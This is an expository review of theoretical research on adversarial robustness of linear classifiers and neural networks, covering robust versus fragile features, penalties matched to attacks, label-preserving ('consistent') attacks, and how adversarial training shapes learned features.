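In an appendix, Tanner and colleagues tried the same ideas on real images with linear classifiers. They used principal component analysis to re-express the images along uncorrelated directions ordered by variance. On CIFAR-10 they kept 2,500 directions and separated cars from trucks. On FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, they kept 500 directions and separated odd-numbered from even-numbered classes.

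They labelled each direction robust or non-robust, using a version of the robustness measure calculated from the student's weights. They then restricted the attack to one group or the other.

| Attacked directions | Boundary error, CIFAR-10 | Boundary error, FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| Robust only | 0.05% | 0.3% |
| Non-robust only | 4.2% | 2.0% |

The non-robust directions account for most of the boundary error, but this is weak evidence for the robustness measure because the researchers chose the cutoff between the groups by hand to produce this result.

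The second test compared three defences, one uniform, one proportional to each direction's variance and one inversely proportional to it. Tanner and colleagues report that the uniform and inverse defences worked better than the proportional one. The proportional defence does little in the model because the ratio Δ/ψ is the same in every direction. With ample data, adversarial training then shrinks all the weights equally and changes no predictions. On CIFAR-10, the standard error was 22.3% before adversarial training and 22.1% with the proportional defence, but 19.5% with the uniform defence and 19.7% with the inverse one. On FashionMNIST it stayed between 3.9% and 4.0% throughout.

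The uniform defence lowered the standard error on CIFAR-10, so this result does not show the trade-off in Proposition 4.2. The likely reason is a shortage of data. CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 training images of cars and trucks, or four for each direction, and before adversarial training the classifier got 7.5% of them wrong but 22.3% of the test images. With so little data, shrinking the weights on directions of small variance reduces overfitting as well as exposure to attack.

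### Directions that cost nothing to defend

Some attacks exploit weights that the student does not need. Tanner and colleagues consider an attacker who can perturb the input only along v = θ + u, where θ is the teacher's weight vector and u is orthogonal to it. The attack moves the student's score in proportion to w·v = w·θ + w·u, where w is the student's weight vector. Adversarial training along u can bring w·u to zero without reducing the student's agreement with the teacher. It cannot do the same for w·θ, because the student's accuracy depends on that product.

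The numerical comparison of the two cases used α = 100, two blocks with 1% and 99% of the features, and a defence matched to the attack. When the attack focused on features orthogonal to the teacher on average, a large enough training budget brought the boundary error to zero, making the robust error equal to the standard error. When the attack focused on the teacher's direction, the robust error was lowest at one particular training budget, so the defender had to tune the budget.

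A student can do little against an aligned attack when all features have the same variance, there is no label noise, and the attack acts only along the teacher's direction. A student that copies the teacher has κ = 1, and its robust error at ε = 0.3 is 23.6%. Turning the student 10° away from the teacher raises its standard error to 5.6% but lowers its robust error only to 23.5%. The student in the two-block example could reduce its exposure by relying more on another useful block, but here there is no other source of information about the label.

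With unlimited data, standard training already gives no weight to directions orthogonal to the teacher, so an attack along them has no effect. Defending these directions helps when data are limited and the weights contain noise. Features that are orthogonal only on average still carry a little information, so discarding them increases error. For example, dropping a block that supplies just 1% of the variance of the teacher's score raises an otherwise perfect student's standard error from zero to 3.2%. Theorem 3.1 does not cover attacks aimed at the teacher's exact direction, so the argument about exactly aligned and orthogonal directions relies only on geometry.

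### How good is uniform defence?

Tanner and colleagues call uniform protection "an inherently effective defence mechanism" in their abstract. It worked well in their experiments, but the attack they defended against was also uniform.

The model allows a more precise statement. A student's robust error depends on its weights only through m, q and A. Setting the derivative of the robust error to zero shows that, unless the attack is very strong, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to

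ψ_ℓθⱼ/(ψ_ℓ + sΥ_ℓ)

for some positive s. With unlimited data, adversarial training gives weights of the same form, but with the defence Δ_ℓ in place of the exposure Υ_ℓ. A defence that matches the attack can therefore reach the lowest robust error of any linear classifier, for any number of blocks, if the training budget is right. Against a uniform attack the matching defence is the uniform one. In the two-block example this holds up to ε of about 1, where even the best linear classifier has a robust error of about 45%.

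With only two blocks, the choice of defence matters less than the comparison at a fixed training budget suggests. With unlimited data, the student's direction depends only on c, and different defences can reach the same c with different budgets. In the example, the uniform defence gives c = 0.75 at s = ½. A defence of (½, 3/2) reaches the same c at a smaller s and produces the same classifier. With many blocks, each defence produces its own family of classifiers, so matching the defence to the attack matters more.

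Uniform adversarial training can increase both robust and standard error when the attack is not uniform. Suppose the attacker in the example concentrates on block 1, with exposures of 1.9 and 0.1. The ratio Υ/ψ is then 0.475 for block 1 and 0.1 for block 2, so block 1 is now the more fragile block and the student should give block 2 more weight. Uniform adversarial training still gives it less. At ε = 0.3, a student with c = 0.75 has a robust error of 14.5% and a standard error of 4.5%, compared with 12.8% and zero for a student with the teacher's weights. Uniform protection is a sensible default when the defender has no reason to expect a particular attack geometry, but it gives no guarantee against an attacker who chooses one.

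### Adversarial training as a penalty on the weights

Adversarial training shrinks weights, so it resembles ordinary regularisation. To see how close the resemblance is, let M be a training point's margin and a = ε_t√P the amount the attack subtracts from it. For the logistic loss and a small a, the attack raises the loss on that point by approximately

a/(1 + e^M) + (a²/2)·e^M/(1 + e^M)².

For a point on the boundary, where M = 0, this is a/2 + a²/8. Tanner and colleagues apply such an expansion to the training points that the student gets wrong after the attack and arrive at ordinary training with the extra penalty

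λ̃₁√(wᵀΣ_δw) + λ̃₂wᵀΣ_δw.

For small budgets, λ̃₁ is proportional to ε_t and λ̃₂ to ε_t². Both also depend on how many training points the attack makes the student misclassify, so the penalty's strength depends partly on the data. Students trained with the approximate penalty had learning curves with the same general shape as those from true adversarial training, although the approximate problem was less numerically stable.

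The second term is a ridge penalty that weights each direction by its level of defence. The first is proportional to the length of the weight vector rather than to its square. The pull of a ridge penalty weakens as the weights shrink, so it never brings them exactly to zero. The first term keeps its full strength, so a large enough training budget sets the whole weight vector to zero at once. Unlike the Lasso, this term does not set individual weights to zero while leaving others nonzero.

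Tanner and colleagues tested whether a well-chosen ridge penalty makes the training budget ε_t irrelevant. They used a single block with variance, teacher strength, defence and exposure all set to 1, and tuned the ridge penalty at each α to minimise the standard error. The standard error still depended on ε_t.

This is because adversarial training, as in the proof of Theorem 3.1, amounts to ordinary training with an extra quadratic penalty and a shifted loss, g(t − a). With a uniform defence, tuning the ridge penalty can compensate for the extra penalty. It cannot in general compensate for the shifted loss, because the shift changes the relative influence of the training points on the weights. The exponential loss is an exception, because the shift multiplies e^(−t) by the same constant for every point, and a different ridge penalty can undo that. The logistic loss is nearly exponential at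 large positive margins, but not near the decision boundary.

The difference matters only when data are limited. If n grows and the ridge penalty grows in proportion to it, ordinary training gives weights proportional to ψ_ℓθⱼ/(ψ_ℓ + s), as uniform adversarial training does. With unlimited data, a ridge penalty tuned for robust error can therefore match the best uniform adversarial training without attacked examples. This is consistent with the experiment, which had finite data and tuned the penalty for standard error.

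### Matching the penalty to the attack

A defender can add a penalty to the adversarial training loss. Vilucchio and colleagues compared penalties for ℓ∞ attacks on features of equal variance. They added λ times the sum of |wⱼ|^k to the loss, where k = 1 gives the Lasso penalty and k = 2 a ridge penalty, and tuned λ separately for each. They calculated the errors from self-consistent equations like those of the block feature model and checked them against simulations in 1,000 dimensions.

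Without an attack, they expected k = 2 (ridge) to do best because the data are Gaussian. An ℓ∞ attack lowers every margin in proportion to ‖w‖₁, which favours k = 1 (Lasso). At α = 1, the best k moved smoothly from 2 to 1 as ε increased, so the best penalty for intermediate ε lay between ridge and Lasso. Across the mapped values of ε and α, Lasso beat ridge when the attack was strong and data were scarce.

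The boundary error explains the advantage. A student's vulnerability to an ℓ∞ attack is proportional to ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. This ratio is √K for a student that uses K features with equal weights, so a student that relies on few features is harder to attack. Among the penalties compared at ε = 0.2 (k = 1, 2 and 3), only the Lasso brought the boundary error to zero as α approached zero.

At the lowest values of α, however, this advantage matters little because all the classifiers are nearly useless. Every student's standard error approaches 50% as the amount of training data approaches zero. In this limit, a ridge penalty produces a student with normally distributed weights, whose boundary error is about 6% at ε = 0.2. The choice is then between robust errors of about 50% and 56%. The result at α = 1 is more useful because the students have learned something about the teacher there, and the best penalty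 still depends on the attack.

Vilucchio and colleagues support these calculations with a bound on the gap between robust error on training and test data. It uses Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of classifiers can fit random labels. The attack adds a term to the bound,

(ε/(2√n)) × the largest value of ‖w‖∗ that the penalty allows,

where ‖w‖∗ is the dual norm of the attack. A penalty on the dual norm controls this term directly. The term grows with ε and shrinks with n, which agrees with the finding that the choice of penalty matters most for strong attacks and small samples. The bound holds for any data distribution but may be loose, so it indicates which penalty to prefer without showing how much it will help. The 2024 preprint promised "significant benefits" from the dual norm, and Vilucchio and colleagues shortened this to "benefits" in the version published in 2026.

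They found the same pattern for the ellipsoidal attacks of the block feature model. A penalty based on the dual norm gave the lowest robust error of those they compared, and its lead grew with ε. In the notation used here, that penalty is proportional to wᵀΣ_vw, so it is largest for weights along the directions most exposed to attack. Adversarial training with a matching defence adds the same quadratic term without an explicit penalty. With unlimited data and a suitable s, either method gives the best linear classifier, which has weights ψ_ℓθⱼ/(ψ_ℓ + sΥ_ℓ). With limited data, however, the explicit penalty improves on adversarial training alone.

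## Attacks that leave the true label unchanged, 2025 to 2026

The robust errors in the previous sections are measured with the correct label held fixed while the attacker changes the input. This is a problem in the 2018 model, because an attack with ε = 2η gives the weak features the same distribution they have in the other class. In the running example, the weak features of an attacked point contribute about −32 to the log-odds of the correct label, and a correct strong feature adds back only 2.9. An ideal observer who knew the whole distribution would put the odds at about four trillion to one in favor of the wrong label. A classifier that agrees with this observer has made no mistake that better training could correct, so the attack may have changed the evidence rather than exposed a fault in the classifier.

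### Judging attacks by a reference classifier

In an early response, *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) proposed that a perturbation should count as adversarial only if a reference classifier gives the input the same label before and after it. For images, the reference would be human vision. If the tested classifier already disagrees with the reference before the attack, the disagreement counts as a standard classification error.

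In their Theorem 1, the reference is a Bayes-optimal classifier and the learner can choose any classifier. Any classifier that minimises a weighted sum of the standard error and this new adversarial error is then Bayes-optimal, so accuracy and robustness no longer conflict.

In the 2018 task the trade-off disappears almost by definition. When the Bayes-optimal rule is both the classifier and the reference, its adversarial error is zero at every budget, including the one that cuts its ordinary robust accuracy to 0.01%. The result therefore depends on the choice of reference. If the reference uses only the strong feature, as a person who ignores faint patterns might, the attack never changes the reference's label, and the classifier's changed predictions count as errors again. Suggala and colleagues accept that a trade-off returns when the reference is not Bayes-optimal. They defend their choice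 by pointing out that people usually supply the labels.

They also show that the ordinary definition leads to the same conclusion if the Bayes-optimal label almost never changes within ε of a point. This condition resembles the class separation that Yang and colleagues measured on images, but the 2018 task does not satisfy it.

### Consistent attacks

When a linear teacher generates the labels, the teacher can serve as the reference for the true label. Vilucchio and colleagues use this reference in *On the existence of consistent adversarial attacks in high-dimensional linear classification*, posted in 2025 and published at ICML in 2026. They call an attack consistent if it changes the student's answer but leaves the teacher's score unchanged, and inconsistent if it changes the teacher's score.

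The definition gives two new error measures:

- The consistent boundary error is the share of points that the student gets right at first and wrong after the worst perturbation that leaves the teacher's score unchanged.
- The consistent robust error is the standard error plus the consistent boundary error.

If a student is identical to the teacher, all features have variance 1, and there is no label noise, the student's ordinary robust error is 23.6% under an ℓ2 attack with ε = 0.3. Its consistent robust error is zero, because any perturbation changes the student's and teacher's scores equally.

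The fragility of the 2018 model also almost disappears if the Bayes-optimal rule is the teacher. For a classifier that adds up the 10,000 weak features, the sum averages 400 on points with label +1, and the usual attack with ε = 0.08 lowers it by 800. A consistent attack has to offset any change in the weak features with a change in the strong one, which can move by only 0.08, so the sum can move by only about 3.

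### When a consistent attack exists

Let θ be the teacher's weight vector and w the student's. An attack δ leaves the teacher's score unchanged exactly when θ·δ = 0. Split w into a part along θ and a remainder w⊥ at right angles to it. The part along θ contributes nothing to w·δ, so the attack moves the student's score by w⊥·δ. With an ℓ2 budget ε, the largest possible movement is ε‖w⊥‖₂, which the attacker achieves by moving along w⊥. A consistent attack on the point x therefore exists if and only if

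ε‖w⊥‖₂ ≥ |w·x|,

apart from ties. An ordinary attack needs only ε‖w‖₂ ≥ |w·x|.

For example, let θ = (1, 1), w = (3, 1) and ε = 0.1. Then w⊥ = (1, −1), so a consistent attack can move the student's score by up to 0.14 and an ordinary one by up to 0.32. At the point (0, 0.1), the teacher's and student's scores are both 0.1. The perturbation (−0.071, 0.071) lowers the student's score to −0.04 and leaves the teacher's at 0.1. At the point (0.1, −0.05), the student's score is 0.25, so only an ordinary attack can flip its sign.

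For other attack norms, ‖w⊥‖₂ is replaced by the distance from w to the line through the origin and θ, measured in the dual norm. When θ·δ = 0, w·δ equals (w − tθ)·δ for every number t, so the attacker gains at most ε‖w − tθ‖∗ for any t. Convex duality shows that the attacker can achieve the smallest of these bounds.

The condition holds for any data. If the inputs are normal with mean zero and covariance Σ, the student's score has variance wᵀΣw, and the share of points with a consistent ℓ2 attack is

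2Φ(ε‖w⊥‖₂/√(wᵀΣw)) − 1.

When all features have variance 1, the fraction inside the brackets simplifies to ε√(1 − r²), where r is again the correlation between the two scores without label noise. The student's consistent robust error at budget ε therefore equals its ordinary robust error at the smaller budget ε√(1 − r²), which is 0.87ε at r = 0.5 and 0.44ε at r = 0.9.

The table gives the errors at ε = 0.3 for such features.

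| Agreement with the teacher, r | Standard error | Ordinary boundary error | Consistent boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 12.6% | 10.9% |
| 0.9 | 14.4% | 14.6% | 5.8% |
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 19.1% | 1.9% |
| 1 | 0% | 23.6% | 0% |

As the student approaches the teacher, the ordinary boundary error rises, which was one source of the trade-off in the block feature model. The consistent boundary error falls, apart from a very slight rise near r = 0. Consistent attacks act only along directions orthogonal to the teacher, which a student can defend without losing accuracy. When the features have equal variance, a student that learns the task better almost always becomes more robust by this measure too.

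High dimension makes even a well-aligned student vulnerable if the budget is a fixed fraction of the input's length. An input with d features of variance 1 has length about √d. With a budget of 5% of that length and r = 0.5, a consistent attack exists for 11% of points when d = 10, 77% when d = 784 and nearly all when d = 10,000. At r = 0.99 and d = 10,000, the share is still 52%. Vilucchio and colleagues checked the formula on 1,000 simulated points at several budgets and dimensions. Their other results use budgets that stay constant in the units of the table, like those of the block feature model, because larger budgets would make almost every point vulnerable in the limit.

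### More training data

As the number of training points per dimension, α, grows, the student aligns with the teacher and consistent attacks become less effective. For the classifier that averages yx over its training points, the factor √(1 − r²) is 0.78 at α = 1, 0.37 at α = 10 and 0.12 at α = 100. At large α, halving this factor takes four times as much data.

Vilucchio and colleagues tuned the student's ridge penalty and training budget at each α and calculated the resulting errors. The ordinary and consistent robust errors start at the same value, because a student with no data is equally vulnerable to both kinds of attack. Both errors fall as α grows, but the consistent error falls faster. Without label noise, the consistent error tends to zero, while the ordinary robust error levels off at the teacher's own ordinary robust error.

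If the teacher's weights come from a continuous distribution, the consistent error does not reach zero at any finite α. A finite number of labels per dimension leaves some uncertainty about the direction of θ, so r stays below 1 and some points remain vulnerable. But if the weights are known to be +1 or −1, a learner can in principle recover them exactly from finitely many points per dimension.

The dual-norm penalty from the previous section also limits consistent attacks, because the dual norm bounds how much they can change the student's output. But for ℓ2 attacks on features of equal variance, the penalty helps only to the extent that it improves the direction of the student's weight vector.

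### Students that rely on directions of small variance

The distinction between robust and fragile blocks returns when the variances are unequal. Vilucchio and colleagues use the same power-law variances as Tanner and colleagues, with exponent β. Their teacher has weight only on the first direction, where the variance is largest. They compare two students whose weight vectors make the same angle with the teacher's. One spreads its remaining weight over the next ten directions, and the other spreads it over the tail of small-variance directions. Both have the same ‖w⊥‖₂, so an attacker can move their scores equally far. But the second student's score varies less, so the attacker can flip its prediction on more points.

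The effect is modest when the students are fairly well aligned. With 1,024 directions, β = 1.5, an average variance of 1 and a cosine of 0.5 between the weight vectors, the tail student is 14% more exposed. At ε = 1, consistent attacks exist for 6.9% of points instead of 6.0%. With a cosine of 0.1, the exposure differs by a factor of more than 3.

The comparison also fixes the angle between the weight vectors but lets accuracy vary. Noise in the tail barely affects ordinary predictions, so when the cosine is 0.5, the tail student has a standard error of 1.3%, while the other student has 16.1%. The more vulnerable student is therefore much more accurate, and standard accuracy is a poor indicator of the weights in the tail.

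### More features than latent variables

To vary the size of the student without changing the task, as d'Ascoli and colleagues did with random features, Vilucchio and colleagues use a latent-variable model. The teacher labels a point from d hidden variables, and the student sees p features derived from them:

- If p is less than d, the student sees noisy copies of only p of the hidden variables.
- If p is at least d, the student sees a noisy copy of every hidden variable, plus p − d features of pure noise. The noise on the copies becomes smaller relative to the signal as p grows, as if the student had taken more measurements of the same quantities.

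The attacker perturbs the hidden variables, which changes the features. The existence condition is the same as before, except that the student's effective weights on the hidden variables replace w, the vector from which w⊥ is derived, and the student's score includes the feature noise. The attacker can't change that noise, so a student whose score contains more of it is less vulnerable.

The table shows how the averaging classifier behaves as p grows. It uses four training points per hidden variable (α = 4), no label noise and an ℓ2 budget of ε = 1 on hidden variables of variance 1.

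| Features per hidden variable, p/d | Standard error | Consistent boundary error | Consistent robust error | Ordinary robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.3% | 20.1% | 52.4% | 62.6% |
| 4 | 24.5% | 23.1% | 47.6% | 65.3% |
| 16 | 20.0% | 25.3% | 45.3% | 67.6% |
| Limit of large p | 17.8% | 26.5% | 44.4% | 68.8% |

Noise that the attacker cannot change makes up half the variance of the student's score at p = d, but only 7% at p = 16d. Extra features therefore make the student more accurate but also give the attacker more control over its score. The gain in accuracy outweighs the added vulnerability to consistent attacks, but not to ordinary ones.

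Vilucchio and colleagues found a similar pattern over the range they studied, using adversarial training with a tuned budget and ridge penalty. As the number of features per training point, p/n, increased, the consistent boundary error rose, the consistent robust error fell, and the ordinary robust error stayed roughly level or rose. The consistent robust error fell faster when α was larger. Simulations with 500 hidden variables matched the calculated curves. The curves for different ratios of d to p cross as α grows, so the best number of features depends on the amount of data.

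They suggest that this may explain why experiments disagree about whether larger networks are more vulnerable. A study that counts only errors on points the model classified correctly before the attack would find that size reduces robustness, while one that counts all errors under consistent attack could find that size improves it.

### The claimed reversal at extreme size

According to Proposition 4.11 of the paper, both consistent trends reverse when p becomes extremely large at fixed α. The consistent robust error then rises towards Φ(ε) (84.1% at ε = 1), and the consistent boundary error falls towards Φ(ε) − ½ (34.1% at ε = 1). These limits are the errors of a student that guesses, and in the proof they follow from r shrinking in proportion to √(d/p).

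This step appears to be wrong for the model as defined. When p is very large, the noise on the copies is negligible, and the pure-noise features have almost no effect on the score of a new point. The student learns nearly as well as it would if trained directly on the hidden variables, so r tends to a positive constant. The proof's formula for the variance of the student's score includes a contribution from the teacher's direction that does not shrink, which contradicts r tending to zero.

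The averaging classifier in the table is a fair test because logistic regression with a large ridge penalty behaves almost the same way. Its standard error tends to 17.8%, not 50%, and its two consistent errors keep moving in the same directions up to the limit. In a different model, where extra features added noise without making the informative ones clearer, the agreement r would vanish.

### Checks on a network and on images

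Vilucchio and colleagues tested whether the pattern depends on the student being linear by training a two-layer neural network with 256 hidden units on data from the latent-variable model. The data had 1,000 hidden variables and between 1,000 and 16,000 features. They attacked the hidden variables by projected gradient descent, removing any component along the teacher at every step. Averaged over ten runs at α = 2, 3 and 4, the ordinary robust error and the consistent boundary error rose with the number of features, while the consistent robust error fell.

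This supports the linear theory, though the experiment varied the number of inputs and kept the number of hidden units fixed. It did not test the more common way of enlarging a network, making it wider or deeper on the same inputs.

The image experiments used MNIST 0s and 1s, and sandals and ankle boots from FashionMNIST. The researchers turned each image into 784 random nonlinear features, trained a linear teacher on them, and relabelled the images with the teacher's predictions. The student received a noisy, transformed version of the features and was trained adversarially with a fixed budget. The consistent boundary error again rose with the number of features. The consistent robust error rose or fell depending on α, so it does not always improve with size. Only the inputs came from real images, and an attack counted as consistent if it preserved the teacher's score, regardless of what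 a person would have seen.

### An unchanged score and an unchanged label

An attack can change the teacher's score without changing its label. If the score falls from 2 to 1, the label is still +1, but the attack is inconsistent. This definition of consistency is stricter than the everyday idea of an adversarial example, in which the picture must still show a pig but may show it slightly less clearly.

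The difference is large even in the simplest model. With features of variance 1, no label noise and ε = 0.3, a student with r = 0.99 has a consistent boundary error of 1.9%. If the attacker only has to preserve the teacher's label, the error is 13.8%, much closer to the ordinary boundary error of 19.1%. As r approaches 1, the consistent boundary error tends to zero, but the label-preserving error tends to 14.0%. The label-preserving error is zero only if the student's boundary coincides with the teacher's.

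This happens because two boundaries that differ by a small angle enclose a thin wedge in which the student and the teacher disagree. A point close to both boundaries, on the correct side of their intersection, can enter this wedge with a short step. More data makes the wedge thinner, but however thin it is, a short step from such a point can still enter it.

However, every such attack on a well-aligned student ends very close to the teacher's own boundary. With label noise, both labels are almost equally likely there, and the attack has again changed the evidence. Requiring an unchanged score excludes these cases, because it fixes the probability of each label. It also excludes attacks that most people would call adversarial, such as one that lowers the teacher's score from very high to high. The consistent errors therefore understate a student's vulnerability to attacks that preserve the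 label.

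## From linear classifiers to neural networks and transformers

A linear classifier can only reweight the features it receives, but a neural network learns its own features in its hidden layers. Adversarial training can therefore change a network's features as well as their weights. The order in which a network learns features also matters, because it can often fit the same data in several ways.

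### Feature purification

In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) studied inputs that each combine about k patterns from a dictionary of d perpendicular patterns, where k is smaller than √d. Each pattern in an input has a positive or negative strength of size between 1/√k and 1. In the simplest case, the label is the sign of the sum of these strengths.

A linear classifier can add up the strengths of all d patterns, but an attacker can then add a tiny amount of every pattern at once. An ℓ2 attack of length τ moves the score by τ√d, and the score is typically about 1, so a length of order 1/√d is enough to change the prediction. No linear classifier does better. A network can ignore every pattern whose strength is below a threshold of about 1/(2√k), much as rounding defeats the attack in Nakkiran's example, and so withstand any attack much shorter than 1/√k.

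Standard training does not find this robust network. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that a two-layer network trained by gradient descent becomes almost perfectly accurate and has almost no robust accuracy, even with unlimited data. Many of its neurons have weights of roughly the form

one pattern + (k/d) × the sum of all the others.

They call the second part a dense mixture. Suppose d = 1,000,000, k = 150 and the theorem's unspecified constants are all 1. On an ordinary input, the mixture changes a neuron's input by a negligible 0.00015 or so. An attack of length 0.05 along the sum of all the patterns changes the neuron's input by 0.0075. About 150 neurons are active and all shift the same way, so the output moves by about 1.1, enough to flip most predictions. Without the mixtures, the same attack would move the output by only 0.0075.

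Gradient descent creates the mixtures. Every pattern correlates slightly with the label, so each step adds a little of every pattern to each neuron's weights. The resulting mixture barely affects the neuron's output on ordinary inputs, so training on them does not remove it. The sum of all the patterns does not depend on the network's random starting weights, which explains why the attack transfers to other networks trained on the same task.

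Adversarial training removes the mixtures and leaves the rest of each neuron almost unchanged. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the robust error then tends to zero, and that training against the single-step fast gradient method is enough to protect against every attack of the same size. They also prove that a network must change its hidden features to become robust in this setting. Low-degree polynomials and the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a network whose hidden weights hardly move, do no better than guessing under ℓ∞ attacks much smaller than those the trained network withstands.

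This differs from the 2018 model, in which the weak features supply most of the accuracy and a robust classifier has to give it up. The dense mixtures supply almost none, so removing them does not reduce accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training left most neurons' weights strongly correlated with their earlier values, as the theory predicts, but real networks did lose accuracy. The standard accuracy of the ResNet-34 networks fell from over 80% to a figure that the paper reports only as over 65%. Allen-Zhu and Li's proof also relies on raising the neurons' thresholds on a fixed schedule and starting adversarial training from a network that standard training has already fitted.

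### A race between robust and fragile patches

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2025) returned to two types of feature. Its images consist of patches, and each class has a robust pattern and a fragile one. A few patches contain the robust pattern at high strength α. The rest contain the fragile pattern at a much lower strength β, about the size of the noise. The attacker's ℓ∞ budget is also about β, so the attacker can replace the fragile pattern with that of another class but can't remove the robust one.

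Either pattern is enough to identify the class, so a network that uses only one of them still fits the training data and is accurate. However, the network is easy to fool if it uses only the fragile pattern. Whether training produces a robust network therefore depends on which pattern the network learns first.

The network is a two-layer convolutional network that applies the same filters to every patch. Its activation function is cubic near zero, so early in training a filter's weight A on the robust pattern grows at a rate proportional to A² times the sum of α³ over the robust patches. Its weight B on the fragile pattern grows at a rate proportional to B² times the sum of β³ over the fragile patches. In Li and Li's simulation, one patch has strength 2 and fifteen have strength 1, so the sums are 8 and 15. This kind of growth accelerates sharply. If both weights start equal, the fragile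 weight in the idealised equations shoots up when the robust weight has only about doubled. The network then classifies its training data correctly, the gradient shrinks, and the robust pattern stays mostly unlearned. Theorem 4.3 proves that standard training leads to this outcome, with standard error near zero and robust error near 100%.

In the 2018 model, the SVM relies on the weak features because together they predict the label better than the strong one. Here the network relies on the fragile pattern only because it learns that pattern faster. This requires fragile patches to greatly outnumber robust ones, which the theorem assumes. If the robust pattern is ten times as strong, for example, there must be more than a thousand fragile patches for each robust one.

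Adversarial training begins the same way. Li and Li's attacker takes one gradient step on the input. The gradient is small while the network's weights are small, so the attack is weak at first and the fragile pattern grows almost as before. Once the network's weight on the fragile pattern is large enough, the attack erases that pattern from the training images and the weight stops growing. The robust pattern survives the attack and keeps growing until it dominates. In the simulation, the change came at about epoch 150 of 1,000, and robust accuracy was zero until then. The initial phase depends on the attack, because an attack that always used its full budget would suppress the fragile pattern from the beginning.

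By Theorem 4.4, the final network's robust error is close to zero. Its standard error must then be close to zero too, so this model, like the previous one, has no trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

Li and Li looked for the same process on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They used the method of Ilyas and colleagues to build images meant to carry only robust or only non-robust features, and tested networks on them throughout training. Networks were more accurate on the non-robust images under standard training and on the robust images under adversarial training. This agrees with the theorem, but later results from Crawford and colleagues suggest that the method does not cleanly separate the two types of features.

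### Whether robust learning needs different features

In Li and Li's model, standard and adversarial training learn different features. In *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions*, Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu (2025) reached the opposite conclusion for a regression task. The target is a possibly nonlinear function of the input's components along a few hidden directions. They proved that, under an ℓ2 attack and the squared loss, the best robust predictor uses only these same directions (Theorem 1).

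The proof takes any predictor and averages its output over all the irrelevant directions. An attacker then gains nothing by perturbing the averaged predictor's input along those directions. Averaging also removes the part of the output unrelated to the target, so an attacker who perturbs only the relevant components does at least as much damage to the original predictor as to the averaged one. The averaged predictor is therefore at least as robust as the original.

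This suggests training in two stages. Standard training finds the directions with the first layer, and adversarial training then fits only the second layer. The number of samples needed for the second stage does not depend on the input dimension d. For polynomial targets with a single hidden direction and Gaussian inputs, the two stages together need a number of samples roughly proportional to d, and nearly all of these samples are used to find the direction.

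In simulations with 100 input features, networks that started from standard training reached a lower robust error than networks trained adversarially from random weights. The same order of training helped a convolutional network on MNIST, where Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues retrained all the layers in the second stage:

| ℓ∞ attack budget ε | Adversarial training only | Standard, then adversarial training |
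|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 91% | 93.8% |
| 0.3 | 82% | 87.2% |
| 0.4 | 69% | 75.3% |

The table gives robust accuracy after 10 or 11 epochs of adversarial training, with roughly equal compute for each run. Such short runs may show only that starting with standard training is faster.

Theorem 1 requires the relevant components to be independent of the rest of the input, and Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues show that it can fail without this condition. Suppose the target is x₁ + x₂, where x₁ has variance 4 and x₂ has variance 1. The best robust linear predictor multiplies the two weights by 4/(4 + s) and 1/(1 + s), where s grows with the attack budget. At s = 1 it is proportional to 0.8x₁ + 0.5x₂. A network whose first layer has learned only x₁ + x₂ cannot represent this predictor. The block feature model has the same structure whenever the teacher uses blocks of different variance. An ℓ∞ attack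 can also change the best direction, even when all variances are equal.

So standard and robust learning need the same features in some tasks and different ones in others. Li and Li's data also fall outside the two-stage guarantee, which assumes that standard training finds every relevant direction. When two patterns carry the same information, standard training can stop after finding one.

### Following adversarial training step by step

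Even when the robust solution is known, training may not reach it. Balcan and colleagues proved that, in the 2018 model, alternating between attacking a linear classifier and fully retraining it may never converge. Each round flips the sign of the weight on a non-robust feature or sets it to zero, so the weights change by at least as much as the weight that was on those features. The procedure can therefore converge only if that weight shrinks to zero.

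Starting from the robust classifier does not help, because the attack leaves features with zero weight unperturbed, so they remain useful and retraining gives them weight again. The equilibrium described earlier avoids this because its attacker perturbs the non-robust features even though the classifier doesn't use them. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium has the same classifier, with zero weight on all non-robust features.

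Li and Li's training also alternates between attacks and weight updates, yet it converges to a robust network. It changes the weights only slightly between attacks. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) gives an exact description of this kind of gradual training for linear predictors, including logistic regression. Each step of stochastic gradient descent draws one new example, applies the worst ℓ2 attack and updates the weights. The inputs come from one or two Gaussian classes, whose covariances must have the same principal directions.

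When d is large and the number of steps is proportional to d, the random path of training stays close to a deterministic curve, the solution of a system of differential equations with a few equations for each principal direction. The gap between the curve and an actual run shrinks almost as fast as 1/√d. Unlike the equations for standard training, those for adversarial training must also track the length of the weight vector, because the damage from an ℓ2 attack is proportional to it.

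For least squares, adversarial training behaves like standard training with a ridge penalty and a learning rate that both change along the way. Let σ be the typical size of the prediction error and ρ = ‖w‖₂/σ. Differentiating the average adversarial loss (half the squared error) gives

(1 + cερ) Σ_x(w − θ) + (ε² + cε/ρ) w, with c = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80,

where θ is the teacher and Σ_x the covariance of the inputs. The first term is the standard gradient, scaled up, and the second is the gradient of a ridge penalty. Their ratio sets the effective penalty. At ε = 0.3 it is 0.27 when the weights and the error are equally large (ρ = 1), and 0.03 when the error is ten times smaller than the weights.

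If training converges, the final weights solve a ridge regression with the limiting value of this penalty. In a direction of variance ψ, they have the form ψθ/(ψ + s), as in the block feature model with unlimited data. The learning rate also affects the limit, so two runs on the same distribution can end with different amounts of shrinkage.

Sabelli also proves that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the robust optimum, even without label noise. In standard noiseless least squares, the gradients shrink with the error, so a small enough constant rate works. An attack adds ε‖w‖₂ to each error, so the update from a single example stays large even when the unperturbed fit is nearly perfect.

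### Transformers that learn from examples

Each model so far is trained for a single task. A transformer can instead learn a new task through in-context learning, using labelled examples in its input without changing its weights. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* studies whether robustness from pretraining carries over to tasks the model has not seen.

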